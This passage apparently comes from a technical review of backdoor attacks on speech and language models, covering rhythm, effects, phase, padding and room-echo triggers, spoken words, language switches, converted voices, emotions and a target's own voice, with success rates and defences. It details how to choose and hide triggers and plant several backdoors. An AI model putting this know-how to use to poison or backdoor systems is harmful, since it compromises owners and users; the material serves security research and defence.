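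The method succeeded 99.05% to 99.97% of the time on ten-word keyword spotting with 150 to 300 poisoned clips, and 97.25% to 99.89% of the time on emotion recognition with 150 to 250. Small changes were much harder for the model to learn. With only 50 poisoned clips, stretching speech to 1.5 times its length succeeded 86.72% of the time, but stretching it to 1.2 times succeeded 10.67% of the time. The likely reason is again natural variation, since many people speak 20% more slowly than average.

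It is less clear that rhythm alone was the trigger. The vocoder processed every poisoned clip, and each clip also gained stretches of pure digital silence. The model could have learned either of these features instead. The weak result for clips stretched 1.2 times suggests that rhythm mattered, because those clips had the same processing. But Yao and colleagues varied only the amount of stretching and the number of clips. A better control would put clips through the vocoder and add the silence without changing the rhythm.

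*Speed Master* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a related attack on speaker identification that needs no vocoder. The attack changes the playback speed, either letting the pitch change too or keeping it constant. Both versions succeeded 98.72% to 99.64% of the time, with a poisoning rate of 0.6% for the first and 2% for the second. After preparing the model with simulated echoes and noise, the researchers played 100 clips through a loudspeaker in a conference room, and the constant-pitch version still worked 90% of the time. Changes in speed or volume can also act as triggers in audio language models.

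### Guitar effects

JingleBack, the attack in *Going In Style*, uses guitar-effects software to alter speech, and the altered sound is the trigger. Koffas and colleagues tested six styles on the 30-word version of Speech Commands. Three used a single effect: raising the pitch by ten semitones, distortion, or chorus, which overlays a slightly delayed copy of the sound. The other three combined several effects. The best style succeeded 96% of the time with at most 1% of the training clips poisoned, and some styles passed 50% with 0.1% poisoned. The backdoors lowered performance on unaltered clips by an average of 0.24 points on the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, although the worst model lost 4.87 points.

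Only two of the six styles worked with clean labels. One combined raised pitch, distortion and chorus. The other made the clip louder, removed low frequencies and added a phaser, which gives a sweeping sound. Koffas and colleagues explain that a dirty-label clip of "down" labelled "yes" already differs from real "yes" clips, so even a simple effect makes the poisoned clips easy to learn. A clean-label clip contains "yes", so the model can get the label right without using the effect.

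Several effects also caused errors in unpoisoned models. The pitch shift and the mix of pitch, distortion and chorus each did so about 70% of the time. Any wrong word counts as an error, but a backdoor has to produce the payload, so poisoning still gives the attacker more control. An attacker who only wants to stop commands from working could apply the effect without poisoning the model.

### Phase changes and padding

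Any recording is a sum of waves, each with a frequency $f_k$, an amplitude $A_k$ and a phase $\varphi_k$, which sets where in its cycle the wave starts:

$$x(t) = \sum_k A_k \cos(2\pi f_k t + \varphi_k).$$

PhaseBack alters the phase of a few frequencies in the speech. According to *Stealthy Backdoor Attack Against Speaker Recognition Using Phase-Injection Hidden Trigger* (2023), human ears are insensitive to phase, yet these changes affect the entire waveform.

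Three groups of experiments on PhaseBack gave different results for how well it works. The first two columns below come from *Breaking Speaker Recognition with PaddingBack* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2023) and *Speed Master*, both by researchers who helped to invent PhaseBack. The last column comes from *Modulation-Based Backdoors* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), whose own triggers are slow, regular changes in loudness or frequency.

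| Model and dataset | *PaddingBack*, 10% poisoned | *Speed Master*, 0.6% poisoned | *Modulation-Based Backdoors*, 5% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| RawNet3, LibriSpeech | 99.34% | 88.25% | 82.56% |
| RawNet3, VoxCeleb1 | 99.11% | 82.74% | 81.34% |
| ECAPA-TDNN, LibriSpeech | 99.49% | 82.36% | 65.76% |
| ECAPA-TDNN, VoxCeleb1 | 98.71% | 69.72% | 63.21% |

The results at a 5% poisoning rate are below those at 0.6% in every row, even though a higher rate should help the attack, so the details of the trigger or the training must matter a lot. At the two lower rates, PhaseBack did better on RawNet3 than on ECAPA-TDNN. RawNet3 reads the waveform, which preserves phase, while ECAPA-TDNN normally uses spectral energies, which retain phase only indirectly.

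PaddingBack, an even simpler attack, adds 600 samples, less than a twentieth of a second, to the end of a clip. The added samples are either zeros or a "wrap" that reuses samples from the clip itself. With 10% of the clips poisoned, the attack succeeded 98.80% to 99.87% of the time on the two speaker models in the table. Recorded silence always contains some noise, so a run of exact zeros is probably easy for a model to recognise.

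This attack transforms only part of the recording, and a defender could remove the trigger by trimming the last few hundredths of a second. Padding is also routine in audio software, so a service that pads its own recordings might activate the backdoor by accident. Ye and colleagues say the attack would need extra training to work over the air. A microphone can't reproduce the zeros, because it picks up noise even when nobody is speaking.

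### The room as a trigger

Sound reaches a microphone directly and also by bouncing off the walls, floor and furniture. If a source played a single instantaneous click, the microphone would record the click followed by many weaker, delayed copies. This recording is called a room impulse response. It depends on the room's size and contents and on the positions of the source and the microphone, according to *Imperio* (2019), a study of adversarial examples played through the air. In theory, even slightly different rooms should have different responses, as *DoubleEcho* (2018) notes.

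Speech is a long series of samples, and each one sets off its own copy of these echoes. Adding them up is called convolution. If $h$ is the impulse response and has $M$ samples, the microphone receives

$$y[n] = \sum_{m=0}^{M-1} h[m]\,x[n-m].$$

Suppose a room has a single echo, which arrives 10 milliseconds after the direct sound and is half as strong. At 16,000 samples a second, the recorded signal is $y[n] = x[n] + 0.5\,x[n-160]$, where $x$ is the direct sound. At multiples of 100 Hz, the echo is in phase with the direct sound and raises the amplitude by half. Midway between those frequencies, it is out of phase and halves the amplitude. Anyone who speaks in that room gets the same pattern. A real room has far more echoes, which also smear each syllable into the next.

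A room's echoes usually hinder attacks, but *Devil in the Room* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses them as the trigger. In its attack, TrojanRoom, the attacker poisons the training data, then triggers the backdoor by speaking in the target room, without any equipment.

The owner's speech in that room also carries the trigger, so Chen and colleagues poisoned only one source class, such as a word or speaker outside the system's list. The attacker doesn't need to measure the room, because a generative network trained on impulse responses from other places can produce likely ones from the room's dimensions, wall materials and the positions of speaker and microphone. The attacker convolves these with clips of the source class and changes the labels to the payload. The remaining clips get echoes from other rooms, so that the model doesn't learn to treat every echo as the trigger. Developers often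 add artificial echoes to training data to make a system more robust, which makes the poisoned clips somewhat harder to notice.

Chen and colleagues tested the attack in five rooms, with three command recognisers and three speaker recognition models. In most tests, they used a loudspeaker in place of a human attacker. They then mapped one room of 6.8 by 5.85 metres in detail and asked five people to speak in person.

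| Test | Command recognition | Speaker recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Loudspeaker, five rooms, 1.5 metres | 92.85–98.52% | 97.41–100% |
| Loudspeaker, one room, over 5 metres | about 89–95% | about 98–100% |
| Loudspeaker, one room, weakest position | 63.4% | 86.1% |
| Five people speaking, 1.5 metres | 43.39–95.05% | 85.71–100% |

Unlike a played trigger, a room-echo trigger tends to get weaker close to the microphone, where the direct sound drowns out the echoes. Performance on clean inputs fell by less than three percentage points.

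In the live tests, the speaker models accepted the five volunteers as the target most of the time, even though none of their recordings were in the training data. This is encouraging for an attacker who wants to pass as someone else, but it also exposes a weakness. The backdoor seems to respond to strangers in general, so the models might also accept an innocent visitor who spoke in the room.

The trigger was fairly specific to the room. When Chen and colleagues simulated speech in a second room with similar dimensions and materials, it activated the backdoor 36.7% to 68.8% of the time in command recognition and 41.7% to 91.7% of the time in speaker recognition. The rates for dissimilar rooms were generally much lower. A few people walking around made little difference, but rearranging the desks and chairs sharply reduced the attack's success rate.

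### Naturalness, poisoning and live use

| Attack | How it sounds to people | Poisoning needed | Can a person produce it live? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PBSM | 98% of clips judged natural | About 1% | No, the tone needs a device |
| RSRT | No listening test | 150–300 clips | Perhaps, but untested |
| JingleBack | 45–89% of words understood, against 95% without effects | Up to 1% | No, it needs effects software |
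| PhaseBack | Designed to be inaudible | 10% for about 99% success | No |
| PaddingBack | Nearly indistinguishable, according to its inventors | 2–10% tested | No |
| TrojanRoom | 21.67% of clips identified as poisoned | At least 5–6% | Yes |

The listening tests measured different things, so their percentages aren't comparable. Koffas and colleagues asked people which word they heard, which measures whether speech is intelligible rather than whether it sounds suspicious. In the "elements of sound" study, ten people judged whether clips sounded natural, and no JingleBack clip passed.

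Chen and colleagues played 30 volunteers examples of tampering before asking them to pick out poisoned clips, which made the triggers harder to hide. The volunteers detected TrojanRoom less often than the four added triggers, whose detection rates ranged from 49.54% to 86.66%. The lowest of these rates was for ultrasound, which people should not be able to hear, so either guessing was common or those clips had some other audible flaw.

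The evidence on PBSM conflicts. Its 98% comes from only 50 judgements, and the automatic quality predictor used by Xiong and colleagues gave it a very low score. The dataset may explain part of the gap, because Speech Commands contains words from nearly 2,000 people and a listener has no reason to think a high voice is wrong. In a speaker recognition dataset, the listener could compare the clip with others from the same person, and a five-semitone rise in pitch would stand out.

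Poisoning rates are easier to compare when the same researchers test several attacks. With 1% of the training data poisoned, the "elements of sound" study found success rates of 90.13% to 96.63% for PBSM and 81.06% to 98.45% for JingleBack. PBSM did better in seven of the eight tests. TrojanRoom needs several times as much poisoned data, probably because the model has to distinguish one room's echoes from those of many others. In the ten-command dataset, 6% of the training data is about 1,850 clips.

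Of the six, only TrojanRoom has worked when people spoke directly into the microphone. Speaking slowly might activate a rhythm backdoor, but people who slow down tend to lengthen vowels and pauses more than consonants, whereas RSRT repeats frames at random. A trigger that converts the voice to another person's timbre, or changes its emotion or accent, is speaker-based.

Needing a device is less of a drawback against speaker recognition than against a keyword spotter, because an attacker with a loudspeaker could play the command to a keyword spotter without a backdoor.

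## Can words or speech sounds be the trigger?

A linguistic trigger can be a particular consonant, a phrase or a switch from English to French. Any speaker can produce it, in any voice or room, and a transcript may record it. An accent counts as a speaker-based trigger because it is a way of pronouncing words. The term "utterances" can also mislead. Zhai and colleagues used it for the triggers in their 2021 attack on speaker verification, but Wang and colleagues describe those triggers in *STEP* as low-amplitude noise.

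Researchers have barely tested words as triggers in speech, although they seem an obvious choice because many voice systems exist to recognise them. None of the 24 entries in Wen and colleagues' table of backdoor attacks on audio and video models has a linguistic trigger. Elsewhere in the same survey, they describe two attacks based on speech sounds but give no success rates for either. There seems to be no published speech experiment in which the trigger is a spoken phrase, a wake word or a change of language, so most of the measurements below come from text models.

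### Speech sounds

A phoneme is the smallest unit of sound that can distinguish one word from another, like the "n" in "no" and the "g" in "go". In a 2024 attack described by Wen and colleagues, Xiong, Xing and Wen replaced selected phonemes in a recording with others and used the replacements as the trigger. They argue that human ears are less sensitive to consonants, so a listener may miss the change.

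Replacing consonants probably hides the trigger better in full sentences than in one-word commands. Consonants tend to be shorter and quieter than vowels, and listeners can often work out the intended word from the rest of the sentence. A one-word command lacks that context, and changing one consonant can turn it into another command, such as "no" into "go" in the Speech Commands dataset.

Substitution may also leave traces of editing where the new consonant meets the old vowel. If the model learned those traces, the trigger would be acoustic, and nobody could activate the backdoor just by mispronouncing a word. Researchers could check this by replacing each phoneme with another recording of the same phoneme. If the backdoor still activated, the model would be responding to the editing.

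If the model did learn the phoneme, some people might activate the backdoor every day. A speaker whose first language has no "th" may say "sink" for "think", which is the kind of substitution an attacker might choose.

The other attack, published by Xiao, Yao and colleagues in 2024, uses certain phonemes already in the speech as triggers. It leaves the audio unaltered, so there is no edit for a listener or a detector to find. The attacker has to control the training process, which optimises the backdoor and ordinary classification together.

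These two goals can conflict. Suppose the trigger in a keyword spotter were simply the sound "s". Every clip of "yes" and "stop" contains it, so the backdoor would ruin both commands, and an ordinary accuracy test would reveal the damage. Xiao and colleagues used multiple gradient descent, a general method for training on conflicting goals. Let $g_1$ be the gradient of the ordinary loss and $g_2$ the gradient of the backdoor loss. In its standard form, the method chooses the weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 that minimises

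$$\big\|\lambda g_1 + (1-\lambda)g_2\big\|^2,$$

then moves the model's parameters in the direction opposite to the resulting vector. If that vector isn't zero, a small enough step reduces both losses. If it is zero, the method has no step that improves both. But no training method can make a clip of "yes" count as both clean and triggered, so the attacker still needs a combination of phonemes that ordinary commands rarely contain.

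It is unclear whether CuckooAttack, which Li, Ge and colleagues published in 2025, has a linguistic trigger. Wang and colleagues report that it injects an adaptive trigger with the help of a phoneme-level auxiliary dataset, and that it makes backdoor attacks on real-world speech recognisers practical. The phonemes could be the trigger, or the attacker could use them to design a sound to add to speech. Adversarial attacks already use phonemes in the second way. Wen and colleagues describe one in which the attackers sampled phonemes in balanced proportions to reduce the data they needed to optimise their noise. The word "injects" suggests an added sound, which would make CuckooAttack's trigger acoustic.

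### Words in a cascade

In a cascade, a spoken word is one of the few triggers that can reach the language model, because the transcript normally leaves out background sounds, pitch and the speaker's identity. An attacker who uses a word as the trigger can therefore put the backdoor in the language model alone, by poisoning its training text. The company could then check every recording and test the recogniser thoroughly without finding the backdoor.

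The attacker could also put a word-triggered backdoor in the recogniser, but a word spoken once might change only the text around it. Fortier and colleagues found a similar limit with their acoustic trigger, which they had to repeat throughout a clip to control its transcript because a single occurrence could not corrupt distant frames. A language model, by contrast, can use a word anywhere in the transcript.

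The attack is easy once the trigger word is in text. In *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark for models that take both images and text, text triggers succeeded nearly 100% of the time at a poisoning rate of about 1%, with a false activation rate near zero.

The Gaperon text models, trained mainly on English and French, show what a trigger phrase can do. Their developers planted harmless backdoors during pre-training so that researchers could study them. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) describe in *LLM Forensics* how three Latin words added to an English prompt make the model continue in French, and a different three make it continue in German. The triggers work up to 99% of the time. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traces the nine-token French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model. The first 10% to 20% of the layers combine the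 tokens into one signal. The signal then passes through the middle layers in a form that simple language detectors miss, so they still classify the text as English.

Training a model on a trigger phrase doesn't always produce a reliable backdoor. The training data of Apertus, another family of text models, included 50 conversations with a trigger for German replies, each repeated twice. In early tests, Antoun and colleagues could not activate this backdoor reliably, and they suspect there were too few examples.

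An obscure Latin phrase makes a good trigger for a text model because users hardly ever type it. *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026), a paper on text chatbots, requires a trigger word to be rare. In the three datasets it examines, "the" appears in 93% to over 99% of conversations, so a backdoor triggered by "the" would be active almost all the time. The paper uses the word "dormant" as its trigger instead.

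In speech, however, rare words are often the ones that recognisers get wrong. Suppose the language model produces the payload with probability $s$ when the trigger phrase is spelled correctly, and never otherwise. If the phrase has $k$ words and the recogniser gets each wrong with probability $e$, independently of the others, the attack succeeds with probability

$$s(1-e)^k.$$

With $s$ at 99%, the results are:

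| Chance of getting each trigger word wrong | Success, one-word trigger | Success, three-word trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 94% | 85% |
| 20% | 79% | 51% |
| 50% | 50% | 12% |

An English recogniser might well transcribe obscure Latin correctly less than half the time. The attacker would do better with an ordinary word that people seldom say to a voice assistant, or with a few common words in an unusual combination. If they knew which recogniser the company used, they could also poison the language model with its likely misspellings.

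An attacker can avoid the recogniser's errors if the model produces the trigger word instead of the user. In *The Model Plants the Trigger*, the user steers the conversation towards a subject that makes the word likely, perhaps by asking about volcanoes, and the chatbot writes "dormant" in its answer. In a voice assistant with the same backdoor, the trigger would never pass through the recogniser, which would only need to transcribe the question well enough to preserve its gist.

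### Words in systems without a transcript

A small keyword spotter has no language model, so a word trigger there is essentially a secret extra keyword. For example, an attacker could relabel clips of "banana" as "unlock". The wake word would make a poor trigger because users say it before every command, but the wake-word detector could learn to respond to a second phrase that only the attacker knows.

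In a speech language model, a backdoor planted with typed words might also respond to the same words when spoken, because speech and text share the language model's embedding space. But a spoken word takes up many more vectors than a typed one, and those vectors vary with the speaker, so they may not resemble the typed trigger closely enough to activate the backdoor.

In *Under the Skin*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used an image to activate a backdoor that had been planted with a typed trigger. They searched for a small change to the image that would make the image encoder produce a vector similar to the trigger word's. The language model doesn't distinguish vectors by where they came from, so the payload appears even though the written prompt doesn't contain the trigger. The attack requires full access to the model's parameters, and they tested it only with images.

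In *Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) poisoned a connector with one example and 49 variants of it, all of a single type, such as text. They activated the backdoor with other types of input, including audio. Most of these tests succeeded more than 95% of the time, and clean inputs never produced the payload. However, the audio carried a computer-optimised perturbation that a person could not produce by speaking, so the result doesn't settle whether a spoken word would work.

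A fairly easy experiment could settle this. Researchers could plant a word trigger in a language model, connect the model to an audio encoder, and ask people to say the word. To plant the trigger directly in audio, they would need recordings of many people saying the word. Krčo and colleagues trained their model on the target speaker's clips alongside other people's speech with correct labels, which taught it to associate the payload with one voice. For a word trigger, the same voices should appear both with and without the word. *Hidden in the Noise* (2025) ran this kind of test on acoustic triggers in audio language models and reports average success above 90% for noise and changes in speaking rate.

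### Languages

A trigger can be a pattern of languages rather than a particular word. *CL-Attack* (2024), which targets text models, cuts a passage into segments and translates them so that the languages follow a fixed order, such as English, then German, then Chinese. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that this trigger depends on a particular combination of languages and stops working once something disrupts the structure. The survey also covers backdoors triggered by the use of a particular language.

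A cascade might accidentally disrupt a trigger that depends on mixing languages. A recogniser set to English may write a German phrase as similar-sounding English words, so the language model would receive only English. In a joined model, the original speech sounds reach the encoder, so a language trigger is more likely to survive. The attacker would have to speak all the languages or play synthetic speech.

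A backdoor triggered by a switch from English to Spanish could activate by accident, and far more often for some users than for others. Many bilingual people change language in the middle of a sentence, so they could trigger it constantly, while people who speak only one language never would. A company that tested the system only with monolingual speakers would miss the backdoor.

Backdoors triggered by ordinary words can also spread between languages. The survey describes TUBA, an attack on text models in which poisoning the training data for one or two languages activated the backdoor in others. With GPT-4o, poisoning the data for a single language activated it in dozens of languages. If this holds for voice assistants, an attacker could poison training data in a language that the company rarely audits and use the backdoor in English.

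### Convenience, accidents and exposure

A spoken trigger needs no loudspeaker or software, and it should survive noise, distance and echoes about as well as any other speech, because developers already train recognisers to cope with those conditions. By contrast, the quiet trigger of Zhang and colleagues often failed against live speech. A filter that removed a trigger word would also remove other speech. These expectations are reasonable, but no speech experiment seems to have tested them.

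The main drawback for the attacker is that other people may say the trigger word by accident. In the invented household service, which handles 100,000 utterances a day, a word that appears in one utterance in 10,000 would occur about ten times a day. If the backdoor worked 95% of the time, nine or ten of those would cause an unwanted unlock. Requiring two unrelated words, each of which appears in one utterance in 1,000, would reduce this to about one every ten days. A longer phrase would cause even fewer accidental unlocks, but the recogniser would have more chances to get it wrong.

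Some attackers want users to activate the backdoor by accident. Someone who wants an assistant to give bad advice about a company could use the company's name as the trigger, so customers would set it off by saying the name. The fine-tuning survey reports that triggers based on a named entity or a whole topic also work across languages in text models.

A word trigger is easier to investigate than most sound triggers because transcripts can be searched for it. In the earlier example, ten deliberate unlocks were hidden among about a thousand accidental ones. If all ten contained a word that normally appears in one utterance in 10,000, it would be about a hundred times as common in the wrong unlocks as in ordinary requests, and a simple word count could reveal it. A phoneme trigger might escape this search, because a recogniser may write the intended word even when the speaker mispronounces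 a consonant. A keyword spotter produces no transcript, so the company would have to keep recordings and transcribe them with a separate system.

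## Can a voice be the trigger?

A speaker's voice can be the trigger, and searching transcripts for suspicious words won't find it. These triggers differ in who must act to activate the backdoor. In some attacks, the attacker must first run the speech through software, while in others a person must speak with a particular emotion. In an attack published in October 2026, the target activates the backdoor just by talking normally, without any action by the attacker at that point.

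### Converted voices

Voice conversion software changes a recording so that somebody else seems to be saying the same words. Most of the change is in timbre, the quality that makes two voices sound different even at the same pitch and loudness. To plant a backdoor, the attacker converts some training clips to one chosen voice and labels them with the payload. The attacker can then activate the backdoor by converting a new clip to the same voice.

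*Towards Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against Speech Recognition via Elements of Sound* presents VSVC ("voiceprint selection and voice conversion"), an attack that uses a voice as the trigger. With 1% of the clips poisoned, VSVC succeeded 92.32% to 99.61% of the time across four keyword spotters and two vocabularies, and clean accuracy fell by at most 0.92 percentage points. In a loudspeaker test, VSVC averaged 80%, compared with 53% for PBSM, a raised-pitch attack tested in the same paper. With clean labels and 9% of the clips poisoned, VSVC averaged 73%.

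In *Fake the Real* (2023), Ye, Mao and colleagues applied the idea to speaker recognition as well as keyword spotting. They assumed an attacker inside a model-training service who can alter the data but not the training settings. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the attack succeeded more than 99% of the time on all four networks. They then tested which voices would activate the backdoor in a speaker recognition model, repeating the test for three trigger voices.

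| Test clips | Trigger voice 1 | Trigger voice 2 | Trigger voice 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Converted to the trigger voice, from a new sample of it | 97.33% | 99.75% | 92.33% |
| Converted to one of four other voices (highest result) | 7.74% | 12.13% | 0.22% |
| The trigger speaker's own recordings | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The trigger seems to be a combination of the voice and the traces of conversion, because other converted voices rarely activated the backdoor and the trigger speaker's real speech never did. The recordings may also have mattered, because the trigger speakers came from audiobooks and the model's training data came from celebrity interviews, with different microphones and rooms. Either way, the attacker can't use the real speaker instead of the software, and that speaker is unlikely to set off the backdoor by accident.

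People who listen to the poisoned clips probably won't notice anything odd. Listeners judged all the VSVC clips natural, and ten listeners found nothing abnormal in Ye and colleagues' clips. In a speaker recognition dataset, though, comparing a poisoned clip with others under the same label would reveal that the voices don't match.

Fine-tuning, or retraining on clean data, weakened these backdoors but did not remove them. VSVC still succeeded more than 45% of the time after fine-tuning on a tenth of the clean training data. Ye and colleagues found that fine-tuning halved the success rate on a keyword spotter but hardly changed it on a speaker recognition model, even after 20 passes through the data. Pruning, which deletes the neurons that are least active on clean speech, reduced VSVC's success rate and the model's accuracy by almost the same amount. All these attacks target models that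 choose from a fixed list of answers, whereas MasterKey, a 2023 attack on speaker verification, has to work on people who enrol after training.

### Several voices at once

An attacker who uses voices as triggers can plant several backdoors in one model, each with its own voice and payload. But if two of the voices are similar, the model receives similar clips with different labels and has trouble learning either backdoor. VSVC therefore computes an embedding of each candidate voice, picks the two furthest apart, and then keeps adding the voice furthest from those already chosen. With three voices, this method had success rates between 92.77% and 97.78%, compared with 87.65% to 92.34% for randomly chosen voices.

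*Pmeta-TLA* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) converts only part of each clip to the trigger voice. A pretrained speech model turns the clip into a sequence of vectors, and a clustering algorithm groups the vectors that represent similar sounds. The method replaces the vectors in one group with their closest matches from recordings of the trigger voice, then turns the sequence back into audio. The spoken word stays the same.

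They planted three of these backdoors together, which requires control of the training process. Each backdoor can interfere with ordinary keyword spotting, so they used a method that removes the conflict between gradients. If $g_M$ is the gradient of the ordinary loss and $g_k$ that of backdoor $k$, the two conflict when $g_k\cdot g_M<0$. In that case, the method replaces $g_k$ with

$$g_k' = g_k - \frac{g_k\cdot g_M}{\|g_M\|^2}\,g_M.$$

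The new gradient is at right angles to $g_M$, so a small step along it no longer makes ordinary performance worse. Huang and colleagues combined this with meta-learning, which trains a model on several tasks so that it learns new ones quickly. Here the new tasks are additional backdoors.

The three backdoors succeeded 98.20% to 99.67% of the time, with 300 to 450 poisoned clips each. A fourth, added later with 250 to 280 clips, succeeded 97.07% to 98.53% of the time. Adding one later would help an attacker whose earlier backdoors had been discovered. Filters that removed high or low frequencies barely affected the triggers, and the backdoors still worked more than 45% of the time after fine-tuning.

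The case for converting only part of a clip is weaker. Huang and colleagues argue that a speaker verification model could catch whole-clip conversion, but they don't report testing their own clips with such a model or with listeners. With a single backdoor, partial conversion also needed about 50 more poisoned clips than VSVC on each of the four networks.

In *SPBA*, Yao, Xiao and colleagues (2025) generated the poisoned speech by using software to transcribe a training clip and a speech generator to read the transcript in the style of a reference recording. The reference can supply an emotion as well as a voice. They planted either three backdoors, triggered by a female voice, a male voice and anger, or five, adding sadness and happiness.

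| Training method | Attack success rate | Poisoned clips per trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.89–98.82% | 200–350 |
| With balanced gradients | 99.15–99.95% | 80–130 |

The balanced version uses multiple gradient descent, the method that Xiao, Yao and colleagues used for phoneme triggers. It greatly reduces the amount of poisoned data, but it requires control over how the victim trains, which someone who only uploads data to a public collection doesn't have. Yao and colleagues also argue that several backdoors are harder to remove than one, but they don't report testing any defence.

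It is unclear whether a real angry person would activate the anger backdoor, because the same generator produced all the triggered clips in training and testing. The model had to distinguish anger from the other triggers, so it can't have relied only on signs of synthetic speech. But it might require both those signs and anger, much as the model of Ye and colleagues seemed to require voice conversion.

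### Emotions a person can perform

*EmoBack* (Schoof, Koffas and colleagues, 2024) uses emotion as the trigger, with recordings of people speaking in different emotional tones. The attacker changes the labels but not the audio. If the trigger is sadness, the attacker relabels other people's sad clips as the target speaker's. Anyone in the system who sounds sad should then be identified as that speaker. Schoof and colleagues imagine a suspect who changes their tone of voice so that a police system takes them for someone else.

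The experiments covered three speaker identification networks and three datasets, with ten English speakers, ten Chinese speakers, and 24 actors in a smaller English set. With the ten English speakers and a poisoning rate of 10%, the attack succeeded 82.0% to 95.3% of the time on the strongest network, ECAPA-TDNN, and 52.4% to 76.3% of the time on the smallest. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the lowest success rate on the smallest network was 18.2%. The attack was much weaker on the actors' dataset, with some success rates of zero at 5%, perhaps because that dataset has only 1,440 clips.

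The study's best result, 98.9%, came from using neutral speech as the trigger. That result is the least useful to an attacker, because people speak neutrally most of the time. The system would identify nearly everybody as the target, and the owner would notice at once. Sadness is a more plausible trigger, and it reached 94.0% to 95.3% on ECAPA-TDNN in English.

Two features of the experiment made the backdoor easier to plant than it would be in practice. Schoof and colleagues relabelled or deleted every clip with the trigger emotion, sadness, so the training set contained no correctly labelled sad speech. An attacker who contributes only some of the data can't remove other people's correctly labelled sad clips, which would train the model to ignore the trigger. The people in the test had also supplied the poisoned clips, so the model had learned from their own sad voices. The police scenario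 would require poisoned recordings of the suspect or a backdoor that generalises to new people, which Schoof and colleagues didn't test.

Pruning was the most useful defence. Lightly pruning half of the convolutional layers substantially reduced the attack's success rate in six of twelve combinations of network, language and emotion, while clean accuracy stayed high. The largest fall was 41.4 points. STRIP-ViTA, which mixes other speech into a clip and checks whether the prediction stays unusually constant, missed many triggered clips even when set to reject a quarter or half of the clean ones. Reducing the number of bits per sample cut the success rate of one neutral-speech backdoor from 94.11% to 11.78%, but did little against sadness and surprise triggers. Researchers have also tried emotion and accent as triggers in audio language models.

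### How a recogniser retains the speaker's identity

A person's natural voice is an obvious trigger for a model that identifies speakers, but a less obvious one for a speech recogniser, which should write the same words whoever says them. The recogniser can ignore the voice without deleting it. As a simplified picture, suppose the encoder turns a moment of speech into a vector

$$h = h_{\text{words}} + h_{\text{voice}},$$

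and the decoder scores each possible word by a dot product $a\cdot h$. If $a\cdot h_{\text{voice}} = 0$, the voice has no effect on the transcript. The training loss depends only on the transcript, so it gives the encoder no reason to remove $h_{\text{voice}}$. A backdoor then only needs to change $a$ so that one particular voice affects the score. Information about the voice may even help with recognition, because the same vowel sounds different from different people.

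Real speech recognisers discard some information about the speaker. In *What does a network layer hear?*, Li, Yuan and Lee (2019) turned a recogniser's internal vectors back into sound and heard the differences between speakers fade in deeper layers. More recent work uses probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from the vectors, to measure what remains. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) reports that probes on a model tuned for speech recognition identified the speaker less accurately in later layers, but better than the baseline in every layer.

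*Beyond Transcription* (2025) found that a probe could identify a speaker's accent from Whisper's encoder. *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026) tested a probe on seven speaking styles, and its accuracy rose from about 51% in the first encoder layer to about 83% in the last, compared with 14.3% for guessing. The vectors for different styles were nearly identical by a measure of overall similarity, so a classifier can use a small difference, and presumably a backdoor can too.

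### The target's own voice

Krčo and colleagues exploit this leftover information in what they call a speaker-activated backdoor. The attacker, perhaps an insider or a dishonest supplier, has access to the model during fine-tuning and has recordings of the target.

The attack has two training phases. Phase 1 makes differences between speakers easier for the model to use. It continues ordinary transcription training on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings, but adds a temporary classifier that must name which of 251 readers is speaking. The combined loss is

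$$L = L_{\text{ASR}} + \lambda L_{\text{spk}}, \qquad \lambda = 0.3,$$

where $L_{\text{ASR}}$ is the transcription loss and $L_{\text{spk}}$ is the speaker-identification loss. The classifier reads the average of the encoder's final vectors, so reducing $L_{\text{spk}}$ pushes the encoder to separate voices more clearly. The attacker then discards the classifier, and the model has its original structure again. For speech language models, Krčo and colleagues instead trained the model to write the speaker's ID number.

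Speech researchers used a similar loss for a harmless purpose years earlier. *To Reverse the Gradient or Not* (2018) compares two ways to train a speech recogniser. One adds a speaker loss, and the other reverses that loss's gradient, which pushes the encoder to remove the speaker's identity. Reversing the gradient might make this backdoor harder to plant, but nobody seems to have tested that, and an attacker who controls fine-tuning could probably undo any protection.

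Phase 2 connects one voice to the payload. The main target was the actor Judi Dench. The training data had two minutes of her real speech and 18 minutes of speech from a voice-cloning model, all with the payload as the transcript. It also had correctly transcribed clips of other people. The test used only real recordings of Dench, from sessions not in the training data.

In the basic version of the attack, the model writes "I am hacked" whenever Dench speaks. These are averages over three training runs:

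| Model | Attack success rate | False activation rate, other celebrities | False activation rate, FLEURS | Word error rate on FLEURS, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium | 90.2% | 1.7% | 0% | 6.69% → 13.24% |
| Parakeet | 97.0% | 0% | 0% | 9.2% → 10.29% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 77.4% | 3.8% | 26.12% | 5.87% → 30.92% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 92.4% | 3.8% | 19.46% | 9.90% → 26.32% |

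Whisper and Parakeet are speech recognisers, and the two Qwen models are speech language models. The backdoor works best on Parakeet, where it rarely fails and does little harm to ordinary transcription. The Qwen models' word error rates rose about as much as expected from their false activations alone, because each false activation replaces a sentence with "I am hacked" and so gets nearly every word wrong.

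Phase 1 isn't necessary for a fixed phrase. Given the same total amount of training, the attack succeeded 83.5% of the time with Phase 1 and 84.9% without it. But skipping it raised the false activation rate from zero to 2.5% and the word error rate on LibriSpeech from 4.15% to 5.43%.

The two versions seem to work differently inside. In both, a probe could distinguish Dench from other people about 98% of the time, but her identity was one of the largest differences between the encoder's vectors only after Phase 1. Krčo and colleagues took 16 clips on which only the two-phase model produced the payload, then copied the output of one late encoder layer from that model into the other. The other model then produced the payload on 12 of the 16. This is good evidence that the backdoor depends on how the late layers represent the speaker, at least for those clips.

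Using cloned speech raised the success rate on Whisper-medium from 72.6% to 90.2%, compared with repeating the two minutes of real speech to fill the same 20 minutes. Replacing some of the cloned speech with four more minutes of real speech added only one percentage point.

### Other targets and similar voices

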